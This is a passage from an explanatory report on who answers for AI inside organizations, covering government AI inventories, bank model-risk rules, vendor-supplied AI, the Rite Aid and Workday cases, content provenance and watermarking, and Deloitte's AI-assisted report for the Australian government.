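The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small companies, published its first inventory in March 2026, two months after that year's deadline. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the agency had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool to combat fraud in pandemic loans. In 2024 it had an internal list of 21 uses, and officials told GAO that by March 2025 the agency had stopped or paused each one, or had never deployed it.

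The SBA's chief information officer changed several times in early 2025, and the current one is also its chief AI officer, a post the White House requires agencies to fill. GAO recommended that the SBA define who does what in reporting AI use cases. The SBA seems closer than the IRS to the simplest failure, in which nobody clearly has the task, although so much turnover would have disrupted even a well-defined role.

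Other governments' registers are hard to compare with the US inventory. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) examined 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Some registers counted systems, and others counted use cases or applications. Every register had a field for the responsible organization, which was filled in for 98% of records. But naming a ministry does not identify a person who can answer for a system. Only the US inventory had a field about appeals.

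Inventories that asked for more information tended to be less complete. The US inventory covered 21 of the 23 topics compared, and its fields were on average 55% complete, while Argentina's covered five topics and was fully complete. Das and Guha also checked national registers against international collections. They could match only nine records between the Dutch register, which has 1,507 entries, and the 168 Dutch entries in a European collection. Different definitions may explain much of the mismatch, but it shows that even a long register may be incomplete.

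Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025, listed 409 systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that it described the technology in some detail but included little about the training and judgment of the people who use it. They warn that such registers could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise".

### How banks list their models

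Banks use models to price loans, measure risk and catch fraud. Model risk management is the discipline of listing, validating and monitoring those models. The 2011 guidance, which the OCC developed with the Federal Reserve, advised banks to make a "specific party" responsible for maintaining a firm-wide inventory, even if each line of business had its own. The inventory was to include models in use, in development and recently retired. The same principles applied to models from vendors.

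The guidance also made a model owner in the business accountable for how a model performs and for promptly identifying new or changed models. Risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use, and internal audit should assess whether the inventory is accurate and complete. At the IRS, by contrast, an outside auditor found the tools that were missing from the inventory.

The OCC also recognized that documentation takes time and that people who know a model well may not see the point of it. It advised banks to provide incentives for good documentation, which directly addresses the problem of staff neglecting records in favor of work that is measured.

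On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced this guidance with a shorter, looser version. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes keeping an inventory as "common industry practice" and no longer asks banks to put a specific party in charge of it. The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC (2024), which insures bank deposits, had set the equivalent threshold for the old guidance at $1 billion. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), regulators will not criticize banks merely for departing from the new guidance but can still act against unsafe practices.

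The new guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank could therefore follow it, list every credit-scoring model, and still have no record of a chatbot that drafts letters to borrowers. The Federal Reserve says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for AI outside the guidance. An article in American Banker criticized this approach for leaving bankers to sort out the hard questions themselves. The regulators plan to ask banks for information about generative and agentic AI. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, still described that request as planned in July.

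In *PS6/23* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, requires a bank to identify one or more senior managers with overall responsibility for its model risk framework. These managers may delegate the work but remain accountable for the framework. Banks that responded to the consultation agreed that the responsible manager would usually be the chief risk officer. The policy took effect in May 2024 and covers banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

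The PRA also defines a model more broadly than the US regulators do. Its definition includes systems with qualitative outputs, such as those that recommend products to customers, so it probably covers much more of the AI that banks now buy. The British rule doesn't give each model an owner, because the senior manager is responsible for the framework as a whole. But under the rule the regulator knows whom to contact, which is often unclear from job titles at large companies.

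### Why banks are ahead

Few companies disclose a registry of AI models, which suggests that AI inventories are not common practice outside banking. The Federal Reserve gives no figures for how common model inventories are, and no survey directly compares banks with other companies.

Pressure from regulators is an obvious reason for banks to keep inventories. US supervisors asked banks for them for 15 years, and a British bank needs a regulator's permission before it can use its own models to calculate its capital requirements. But a rule is evidently not enough to ensure a complete inventory. US federal agencies have had a legal duty to list their AI since 2022, and many of their inventories are still incomplete.

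Banks also have a step where someone is likely to notice an unlisted model. Under the 2011 guidance, models went through validation and approval, and internal audit then checked the list. The IRS had no equivalent step for contracted AI, because procurement staff could sign a contract without anyone asking whether the service used AI. As of May 2025, the IRS had not added AI governance to its checklist for new purchases.

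Traditional bank models are also easier to list. Specialists build or buy them for a defined purpose, often at considerable expense, and mistakes can cost the bank money directly, whereas an employee can start using a chatbot in a minute. This may be the most important difference, and if so, banks will find their newer AI about as hard to track as everyone else does. Because the new guidance has so little force, how banks treat their inventories now should partly show why they kept them. The lists should deteriorate if they were mainly meant to satisfy examiners, but if they are useful, banks will maintain them and probably extend them to generative AI on their own.

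### Paperwork, or the basis for other controls

Critics of inventories have plenty of evidence. The IRS tool for insider threats took more than two and a half years to reach the list, and both entries for modernizing old code in the June 2025 inventory described projects that the IRS had retired by September. The Justice Department's repeated sentence contains no information about any particular system. Reviewing entries properly also takes time from the same people an organization needs to run and test its AI.

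The usual argument for an inventory is that an organization cannot control AI it doesn't know about, and the GAO audit has examples. In 2024 the IRS used the start dates in its inventory to schedule risk reviews that the White House required. Some dates were wrong, so the agency risked missing the deadline until GAO pointed out the errors. ID.me's AI had not been through the oversight process because nobody had listed it.

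An accurate list can also save money if people use it to make decisions. If nobody does, the critics are right that it is paperwork. Two IRS units had AI that analyzed the same tax form for possible audit issues. Officials responsible for one of the tools said they might have avoided spending time and resources on a newer version if they had known earlier about the other unit's work. But IRS policy did not require anyone to consult the inventory before starting a project, and even the central reviews of 2024 did not check it for similar tools.

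The two sides mostly disagree about how much to record. Few critics would object to a line listing a tool's name, owner, vendor and model, and with that line the insurer's contract manager would have known whom to send the release notes to. Filling in every field is worth the effort for AI that can delay a payment or trigger an investigation, but hardly for a program that summarizes meetings. Similarly, the Federal Reserve says that a bank may only need to identify models that matter little and watch for changes that would make them important.

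A short entry is also easier to enforce. An organization could refuse to renew a contract or issue logins until the inventory lists an owner for the tool, which would give managers who want the tool a reason to fill in the form. The person who keeps the inventory would need the authority to hold up a purchase, which the IRS's team did not appear to have. This would work only if someone recognizes the tool as AI when they buy it, and the officials dealing with ID.me did not recognize that they were buying AI.

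## AI that arrives through vendors

The officials who dealt with ID.me had at least signed a contract, which gave somebody a chance to ask how the service worked. AI can also reach an organization through a software update, a supplier's switch to a new model or an employee's browser, with no purchase for anyone to review. The organization may still have to answer for what that AI does. A contract can let the organization recover some of the cost from the vendor, but it helps prevent harm only if it gets information to someone who can act on it.

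### Five routes into an organization

Everyone involved in buying the insurer's sorting tool knew it was an AI product, so the legal team read the contract, the security team asked how the vendor protects data, and the claims team tried the tool before the company paid for it.

AI features added to software the company already uses are easier to miss. Suppose the insurer's document program gains a button that summarizes medical reports. The button costs nothing extra, and the IT administrator who could turn it off sees it as one line in a long list of updates. A vendor's change of model, like the one in the sorting tool, is even harder to notice because it doesn't add a button.

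Contractors can also use AI to deliver a service. For example, an insurer might pay an outside firm to assess damaged cars. If the firm starts using AI to estimate repair costs from photographs, the insurer will receive the same kind of report as before.

Staff bring in shadow AI. For example, a handler who wants help with a difficult letter pastes a customer's complaint into a free chatbot. The chatbot's provider is then in effect a supplier, but the insurer has no contract with it. The handler accepted the provider's standard terms, which probably contain few of the protections the insurer's lawyers would have asked for.

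| Route | Who could notice | Existing review it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| Bought AI product | Procurement, legal, security and the business unit | Purchasing review |
| AI feature added to software already in use | IT administrators and users | Usually none before the contract comes up for renewal |
| Vendor's change of model | Whoever receives the release notes, and staff who see the outputs | Usually none, since IT mainly checks changes that it makes itself |
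| AI used by a contractor | The manager who receives the contractor's work | A review of the service at signature, which may not cover how the contractor does the work |
| Shadow AI | Colleagues and line managers, IT if it monitors web traffic, and finance if the employee claims the cost | None |

The person who brought in a shadow AI tool knows what it is and could add it to the inventory in two minutes, but would have to admit to breaching policy. A short reporting form, a decent approved chatbot and a promise not to punish past use would probably uncover more shadow AI than a ban would. This is a guess based on research into why people stay silent, and nobody seems to have tested it on shadow AI.

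### Why purchasing review misses most of them

A purchasing review normally happens once, before the buyer signs the contract. If the insurer's contract lasts three years and the vendor changes the model every six months, the insurer will sort claims with six versions of the tool, and the review will have covered only the first.

Spending triggers the review, so a free feature or a free chatbot avoids it. So does a $20 subscription that an employee puts on a company card, if the company reviews only larger purchases. But price is a poor guide to harm. The insurer pays nothing for the button that summarizes medical reports, yet an error in a summary could lead the insurer to reject a customer's valid claim.

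Buyers have also long asked whether a supplier is secure and reasonably priced, but the answers can stay true while the tool's behavior changes. After the model swap, the insurer's vendor still encrypts the data, stores it in the same place and charges the same fee, so its answers to the original questionnaire are still correct.

Suppose the insurer sorts 10,000 claims a month. The old model sent 4% of them to the fraud queue and the new one sends 7%, an increase of 300 claims a month. If the insurer had run 1,000 closed claims through both versions, the old one would have flagged about 40 and the new one about 70. Staff already knew how those claims turned out, so they could have checked whether the extra ones were fraudulent. The test requires none of the vendor's secrets, but the insurer lacked the three things it does require: notice before the switch, access to both versions and somebody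 whose job is to run it.

Adding questions about AI to the purchasing form would help with bought products and some contractors. It would not help with a model change in the second year, because procurement will have moved on to other contracts and have no reason to look for one.

### What auditors found in 13 federal purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved.

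When GSA bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GAO accepts that agencies can get new capabilities faster when vendors take the lead like this. But if the contract has no terms about AI, the agency runs a greater risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", in which the AI becomes less reliable over time.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help write plans for reducing the damage from natural disasters. It used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. Officials knew they were buying AI and saw the need to test it after the award, but they found that they could not require the vendor to do so because the existing contract limited the terms they could add.

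Another FEMA tool used aerial images to find buildings damaged in disasters. Officials told the vendor that the model struggled to distinguish between types of dwellings, but they didn't document the problem. FEMA later extended its use of the vendor for 12 months, so staff in other parts of the country could have relied on the tool without hearing about the problem. By February 2026, FEMA had retired both tools.

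Veterans Affairs similarly recorded no lessons when it dropped a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses, although it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. None of the four agencies required staff to collect such lessons. Officials told GAO that they had needed to work out on their own how to buy AI. All four have agreed to change their policies.

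Two programs did better. Maven, a military program that uses AI to pick out possible targets in images, began without clear requirements, and officials found they could not hold vendors accountable. They are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. GSA repeatedly runs the same tests on the leading AI models, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices. The insurer needed a similar test, although GSA can spread the cost across many agencies.

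GAO chose the 13 purchases for their variety, so they cannot be used to estimate how common these problems are. It found the civilian purchases mainly through public AI inventories and news reports, which would miss most shadow AI and any contractor's AI that nobody had noticed. This makes the study better evidence about purchased products than about the other routes by which AI arrives.

### Each company points to the next

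Many large organizations have believed that someone else is responsible for these risks. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports a February and March 2024 survey of senior executives at 1,000 organizations with annual revenue of at least $500 million. In the survey, 88% placed responsibility for the risks of generative AI on the companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on.

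The wording makes this result ambiguous. Respondents rated their agreement that developers, rather than the organizations that use the models, "will be responsible for the mitigation of all associated risks", and some may have been predicting what the law would say. In the same set of statements, 72% agreed that employees and end users will play a pivotal role in identifying and mitigating risks. If everyone answered both, at least 60% must have agreed with both, though the two are hard to reconcile. Some people probably tend to agree with survey statements in general, and Reuel and colleagues list a bias towards positive answers among their study's limitations.

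None of the 2026 surveys described earlier repeated the question. The closest result is IBM's finding that most technology executives consider themselves accountable for AI they do not fully control. IBM asked different people a different question, so its finding may not mean that deployers have become more willing to accept responsibility in two years. Some of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed in 2025 still held the provider accountable.

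The people who build AI often see its risks as someone else's responsibility too. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Many did not think the questions in responsible AI guidelines were theirs to answer. Engineers build AI from modules that other people wrote and pass the result on, and they thought some of the work of preventing harm belonged to the previous or next person in the chain. This view is understandable, because an engineer at the AI laboratory can't know that an insurer will use the model to look for fraud. But combined with the deployers' view in the survey, it means that nobody takes responsibility for the risk.

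*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) adds that the companies in a chain may not know who the others are. It calls the limit of what one company can see the "accountability horizon". The insurer can see its vendor, and perhaps the name of the laboratory behind it, but not where the laboratory got its data. The vendor can see the laboratory's published terms but not the customers waiting for their money. It is therefore unrealistic to ask one company to oversee the whole chain, but each could still pass on what it knows to the company next to it. The insurer's vendor did this badly when it put a change of model in its release notes as if it were routine.

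### Rite Aid and the two vendors it did not question

A US case from 2023 shows how a regulator can treat a deployer that knows little about the AI it bought. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from two vendors in hundreds of its stores. The technology compared customers' faces with a database of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct.

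According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the system sometimes matched a customer with someone added to the database because of an event thousands of miles away. It also flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. The FTC said false matches were more likely at stores in neighborhoods where Black or Asian residents were the largest group than in those where White residents were.

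The FTC took action against Rite Aid as the company that used the system. Its complaint alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy or asked either vendor about it before using the system. It also alleged that Rite Aid had failed to consider the risk of misidentifying people, including the higher risk to some customers because of their race or gender.

The two sides settled in December 2023. As Inside Privacy reports, Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for five years and to set up a monitoring program if it later uses such systems for certain purposes. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations, according to Progressive Grocer, and a settlement doesn't prove them or bind courts in later cases.

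The allegations are useful to other deployers mainly because they concern basic steps. Rite Aid could have emailed its vendors to ask what testing they had done. Someone assigned to review its records could also have noticed patterns such as one person setting off alerts in dozens of stores. The FTC did not fault Rite Aid for failing to understand the algorithm's inner workings.

### Mobley v. Workday

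In another US case, Derek Mobley sued the software vendor Workday rather than the employers that used its software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with the software, and all of them rejected him. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

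The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday, and Mobley amended it. On July 12, 2024, the federal court in Northern California allowed part of the amended complaint to proceed. US employment discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents, and the court held that Workday could be an agent if its customers had delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Otherwise, the court reasoned, companies could escape liability by handing their hiring decisions to someone else, or to AI. The court dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but kept the claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent.

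Law and the Workplace (2024) notes the court's view that many software vendors are not agents, because employers have not delegated any of their traditional functions to them. By that reasoning, a program that only stores applications would be treated differently from one that rejects them.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she did so because evidence common to all the applicants could show whether the system disadvantages people over 40, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. The group could be very large, since Workday said in its filings that its software had processed about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

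The parties then had to establish which employers used the AI. Workday had acquired HiredScore in 2024, which let it offer customers two more AI features. Workday wanted to leave HiredScore out of the case, but the judge ordered it to list the customers that had enabled AI features. HR Dive reports that both HiredScore features were among those Workday would use to compile the list. An employer could have bought ordinary recruiting software, turned on an AI feature added later, and ended up on a list in a discrimination case.

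In March 2026, Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reports. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes how another judge decided two disputes about evidence in Workday's favor on May 29. Workday did not have to hand over the data from its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. It also did not have to produce its customers' data on applicants, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday had a legal right to obtain that data on demand. Some of the third parties that the plaintiffs had asked for data had told them to get it from Workday.

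On June 22, Judge Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed. Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability depends on whether its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the decisions. On July 6, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling in the middle of the case (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminated.

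Although only the vendor is on trial in this case, the same laws apply to the employers, and the rulings add a possible defendant without clearing them. The July 2024 ruling rests on the idea that delegating a decision must not eliminate liability for it. Together with Rite Aid, the case suggests that a US deployer should expect to be held responsible for what AI does in its name, and that the vendor may also be liable if the deployer delegated the decision itself. Courts elsewhere, or in a dispute over insurance claims, could divide liability differently.

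### What a contract can shift

Some contract terms, such as indemnities, commit the vendor to repaying certain losses or legal costs, usually up to a limit. Suppose delayed claims cost the insurer $400,000 in compensation and extra work, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or $150,000. The insurer would still pay at least $250,000. An indemnity also could not have reversed Rite Aid's five-year ban on using facial recognition.

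Other terms create a duty to inform or give the deployer some control. These do more to help the tool's owner.

| Contract term | What the insurer could do with it |
|---|---|
| Thirty days' notice of any change of model | Test the new version on old claims |
| Right to stay on the old version for a time | Delay the change if the test goes badly |
| New AI features stay off until the customer turns them on | Decide on each feature and add it to the inventory |
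| Results of accuracy and bias tests for each version | Compare them with its own results |
| Notice of serious faults that other customers report | Look for the same fault before it does harm |
| List of the AI that a contractor uses in the service | Add it to the inventory and ask about it |

Deployers and their lawyers already ask vendors for some documents and contract terms that address AI risk. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers to get documents showing how a vendor tests for bias, and contractual assurances about discrimination and data. White House guidance from April 2025 directs federal agencies to put terms on privacy, testing and risk management into their AI contracts. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also requires certain terms in contracts with suppliers that process personal data.

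Maatman and colleagues, who write for a firm that defends companies, recommend that businesses using AI in hiring have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay confidential. A vendor that does so may be reluctant to show customers the results, since sharing them could jeopardize their confidentiality. Workday's "AI Fact Sheet" stated that the company tests for bias, and the court ruled that mentioning the tests did not oblige Workday to reveal them. A buyer who wants to rely on such tests should therefore negotiate for the results before signing.

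A small company may be unable to get these terms from a large vendor. Standard clauses that many buyers use would help, and officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that they wanted government-wide clauses on information security. Even a good clause fails if nobody acts on the notice, as happened with the insurer's release notes. The contract should name the tool's owner as the recipient of each notice.

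### When the vendor will not disclose

Deployers often object that they can't be responsible for what a vendor refuses to show them, and they are partly right. The insurer can't inspect the training data of a model that its vendor rents from somebody else. Expertise is scarce too. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed had trouble getting access to specialists, and officials at the federal standards institute said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist. An owner who is required to understand the inside of the model has an impossible job, which Porter and colleagues would consider a badly made assignment of responsibility.

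A deployer's own records, however, contain much of what it needs to know. The insurer can count the claims that go to the fraud queue and measure how long honest customers wait and which groups wait longest, all without the vendor's help. The White House guidance recommends that agencies test AI on data that the vendor can't access and that resembles the data in actual use, and only the deployer is likely to have such data.

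This works less well for a small organization. Suppose an employer screens 100 applicants, half of them over 40, and the tool passes 10 of the older applicants and 15 of the younger ones. That gap could easily be chance. With 10,000 applicants and the same proportions, chance would be very unlikely to explain it, but few employers have that many applicants. Each company that turned Mobley down saw only its own rejections, and the court called Workday the "common denominator" among them. Yet Workday had no established right to its customers' data. The pattern may therefore be too small for any one customer to see, while the vendor lacks a clear right to examine it. The objection is strong in that situation, and customers would need to pool their results or have the vendor test across all of them.

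Ignorance is a weak excuse when the deployer never asked. Under Thompson's rule, ignorance excuses only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. In its complaint against Rite Aid, the FTC alleged that the company sought no information from its vendors. Asking is useful even when the vendor refuses. An insurer whose vendor won't give notice of model changes knows that the tool could change on any day, and can limit what the tool is allowed to do. It could let the tool send simple claims for quick payment but have a person confirm every referral to the fraud queue. That would take back some of the time the tool was meant to save, and the head of claims, as the tool's owner, would have to decide whether the tool is still worth having.

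## Provenance of data, models and outputs

If a customer asks an insurer how a strange letter about a rejected claim came to be written, the insurer needs to know where the data behind the decision came from, which model was running that day, and whether a handler used a chatbot for the text. These are all questions of provenance, but different people know the answers. New laws deal with part of the problem, mainly by making AI companies mark what their tools produce, but they do little for ordinary business documents. In one well-documented failure, a Deloitte team knew it had used AI on the text of a report for the Australian government but did not tell the client.

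### Three questions in one word

| Question | Who can usually answer it | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from, and on what terms? | The data team and legal | Dataset documentation |
| Which model and version is running, and what is it built on? | Engineering for a model built in-house, procurement and the vendor for a bought one | AI bill of materials |
| Did AI make this text or image? | Communications for published material, the business unit for everything else | Content credentials, a watermark or a note from the writer |

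An organization can answer one of these questions well and know nothing about the others. The insurer might have permission to use every claim file and still not notice that a vendor changed the model without telling it.

A policy that "the company maintains the provenance of its AI" therefore makes nobody responsible for doing so. The legal department will think of licenses, IT of version numbers, and communications of labels on pictures. Each department can follow its own reading of the policy while nobody keeps track of the letters that handlers write. Content provenance is a main theme of the US standards institute's guide to generative AI, but a company that copies the phrase still has to decide who is responsible for it. It would do better to name someone for each question, for example a data manager, the owner of each tool, and whoever approves a document before it goes out.

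### How the records work and where they fail

Dataset documentation accompanies a dataset and describes who collected the data, from whom and on what terms, what they changed, and which uses are prohibited. It tends to fail when people combine data. Suppose an analyst merges the insurer's motor claims with invoices from a chain of garages and saves the result under a new name. The garages agreed to let the insurer use the invoices to check bills, but not to train a model. That restriction is recorded only in the original file's documentation, and only the analyst knows that it applies to the new file.

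An AI bill of materials lists a model's name and version, the model it was built on, and its training datasets, software libraries and licenses. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing software components, now have fields for models and datasets. But the list describes the model at a single moment, and a vendor can change a rented model the next day. A company that holds a copy of a model can compute a digital fingerprint of the file and compare it with the one on the list. The insurer uses the model through its vendor, so it has no file to check. It relies on the vendor's notices to keep the version field in its AI inventory accurate.

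Content credentials follow a standard called C2PA, named after the industry coalition that develops it. An image generator attaches a statement to each picture that AI created it, computes a fingerprint of the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then check who signed the statement and whether the picture has changed since. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed entry, so the file builds up a history. A program that doesn't support it may remove the credentials or leave credentials that no longer match the picture. Missing credentials prove nothing about a picture's origin, because most pictures never had any. A valid signature shows who signed the statement, but the statement could still be false.

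A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive the loss of the metadata, the descriptive information stored in a file. In one method for text, the generator uses a secret key to split the vocabulary at random before each token (a word or part of a word), and leans towards one half. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can count the favored tokens. In text without the watermark, about half of the tokens will be favored by chance. For G favored tokens out of T, the detector computes:

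z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

The higher the score, the less likely it is to be chance. Suppose that 65% of the tokens in watermarked text are favored.

| Text | Tokens | Favored | z | How often unmarked text would score this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full letter from a chatbot | 200 | 130 | 4.2 | Less than once in 50,000 |
| The same letter after a handler rewrites half of it | 200 | 115 | 2.1 | About once in 50 |
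| A short paragraph from a chatbot | 40 | 26 | 1.9 | About once in 25 |

To catch the half-rewritten letter, the insurer would have to accept about 200 false alarms for every 10,000 letters that people wrote without a chatbot. Handlers usually edit what a chatbot gives them, so watermarks will work least well on the kind of text a deployer produces most.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) takes account of these limits. For images, audio and video, providers who sign it generally commit to using both signed metadata and a watermark, since neither is enough alone. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short text doesn't need one. Providers may also restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, so the insurer might be unable to run the test.

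### One image, from the vendor's tool to the website

Suppose the insurer's marketing department wants a picture of a flooded street for a web page about storm claims.

| Step | What happens to the record | Who could have kept it |
|---|---|---|
| A designer generates the picture in a vendor's tool | The file has signed credentials and a watermark | The vendor, which did; the designer could also save the original |
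| The designer crops it in an older editing program | The program drops the credentials, though the watermark probably survives | IT, by supplying an editor that supports credentials |
| The designer adds it to the company's image library | The library has no field for how someone made an image | Whoever runs the library, by adding one |
| The publishing system makes smaller copies for the website | The system strips all metadata | The web team, by changing a setting |
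| A communications manager approves the page | The manager sees only a picture | The manager, by asking the designer |
| A newspaper copies the picture | The watermark may remain, but the newspaper needs the right detector | The newspaper, by asking the insurer |

Nobody here did anything unreasonable. The web team had a good reason to strip the metadata, since doing so makes pages load faster and removes the record of where photographs were taken. A required source field in the image library is probably the easiest fix, because the designer still remembers where the picture came from when adding it. The communications manager is the natural owner of the question but doesn't control the library, the editor or the publishing system.

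The EU code does not solve this problem either. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, providers must make their marks robust to ordinary handling such as screenshots, but the code only encourages online platforms to preserve metadata.

### What providers and deployers must disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The July amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk AI did not change the substance of Article 50's duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the amendment gave providers until December 2, 2026 to mark the output of systems placed on the market before August 2. A vendor that builds on a laboratory's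 model may rely on the laboratory's watermark, but under the code the vendor stays responsible for the marking.

Deployers have a narrower duty. The European Commission explains that they must disclose deepfakes, which include realistic but false images of existing people, places and events. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A picture of a recognizable street in a town that really flooded might well count as a deepfake, while one of a generic street probably would not. Somebody at the insurer has to decide, and the communications manager can't if nobody mentions that the picture came from an AI tool.

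The exemption for reviewed text nearly makes ownership a legal condition. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), which discusses the draft guidelines, having a person "check" the text is not enough, because the exemption requires substantive editorial oversight with clear accountability. Penalties can reach 3% of turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026). The trade site emailexpert (2026) advises legal, compliance and marketing operations to agree on which uses need a label, but this leaves open who decides if they disagree.

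About 190 organizations had signed the voluntary code by the end of July. Its section for deployers covers internal compliance processes, staff awareness and editorial control.

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since September 1, 2025, divide the work among more parties. The comparison below draws on them.

| Who | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Company offering the AI tool | Marks outputs in machine-readable form | Adds metadata with its name or code and a reference number, plus visible labels in many services |
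| Online platform | Encouraged by the code to preserve metadata | Checks the metadata and labels content as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected |
| Organization that publishes the content | Discloses deepfakes and some text of public interest | Declares AI content and uses the platform's label |

When a customer in China asks for content without a visible label, the provider must explain the customer's own labeling duties and keep a log for at least six months. Cropping a picture doesn't remove the log. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reports that Zhipu AI's chatbot Qingyan adds a disclaimer to any text a user copies. If a claims handler used such a chatbot, the disclaimer would stay in the copied text unless the handler deleted it. Most handlers now have to add such a record themselves.

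Most of an insurer's letters fall outside the deployer's duties in both places, because a letter to one customer about one claim is neither a deepfake nor a publication.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system that penalizes jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. CFO Dive reports that the contract was originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte proposed using generative AI to analyze the system's code, and the department agreed to a particular tool, which ran on the department's own account.

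Deloitte's team also used AI on the text at the end of the project. In a letter that the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said staff had used ChatGPT and the firm's own MyAssist tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations.

Three days before Deloitte's final report was due, an official at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sent the firm a list of formatting problems, including three footnotes whose links led to missing pages. In the emails, which the department has released, these were treated as links to repair. Links often break, so the missing pages were only weak evidence that anything else was wrong with the footnotes.

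In August 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media to the errors, according to Fortune (2025). When a journalist asked about publications that did not exist, Deloitte assured the department that the mistakes were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about a judge's quotation attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

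On September 2, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that AI had caused the errors and that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations knew this. But Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, wrote in a letter the department released that Deloitte had never given AI as the cause. Rishniw also noted Deloitte's admission that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte repaid the money, about 22% of the original contract value.

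The methodology in Deloitte's corrected report describes the AI used with the client's consent to analyze the code. Deloitte's letter listing the corrections doesn't mention adding a similar description of the AI that worked on the citations. Another corrected version followed in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

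Deloitte's accounts of its review are hard to reconcile. In September, it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI's output but had not caught every error. In October, its chief executive apologized because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)). By December, the partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm, according to an Australian Financial Review article that Media Dragon reposted as *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025).

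### Who should have known how the text was made

Deloitte was mainly responsible. Its team knew what it had done, had received training on AI, and was subject to a policy on telling clients about AI use. The partner in charge was presumably the report's owner. The draft seems to have lacked a note that AI had completed the citations, which would have given any reviewer a reason to look up every source. Checking the report's more than 140 footnotes might have taken a day or two.

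The department had less chance to find out. It had assessed one AI tool for one task and could not see what Deloitte's staff typed into another. It could still have asked, on delivery, which parts AI had helped to write. After the story broke, the department's staff checked the citations one by one. One footnote ended in a web address followed by a repeated "dewr.gov.au+2", which looks like text left over from a chatbot's source links. The checker marked the footnote accurate, presumably because the source existed. Staff were checking whether the references were right, and nobody had asked them to work out how Deloitte had produced them.

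Watermarks would hardly have helped, since citations are short and people edit them. The report might not have carried the kind of label the EU requires either, because Deloitte could have claimed the exemption for reviewed text. However, its chief executive's apology would have weakened that claim.

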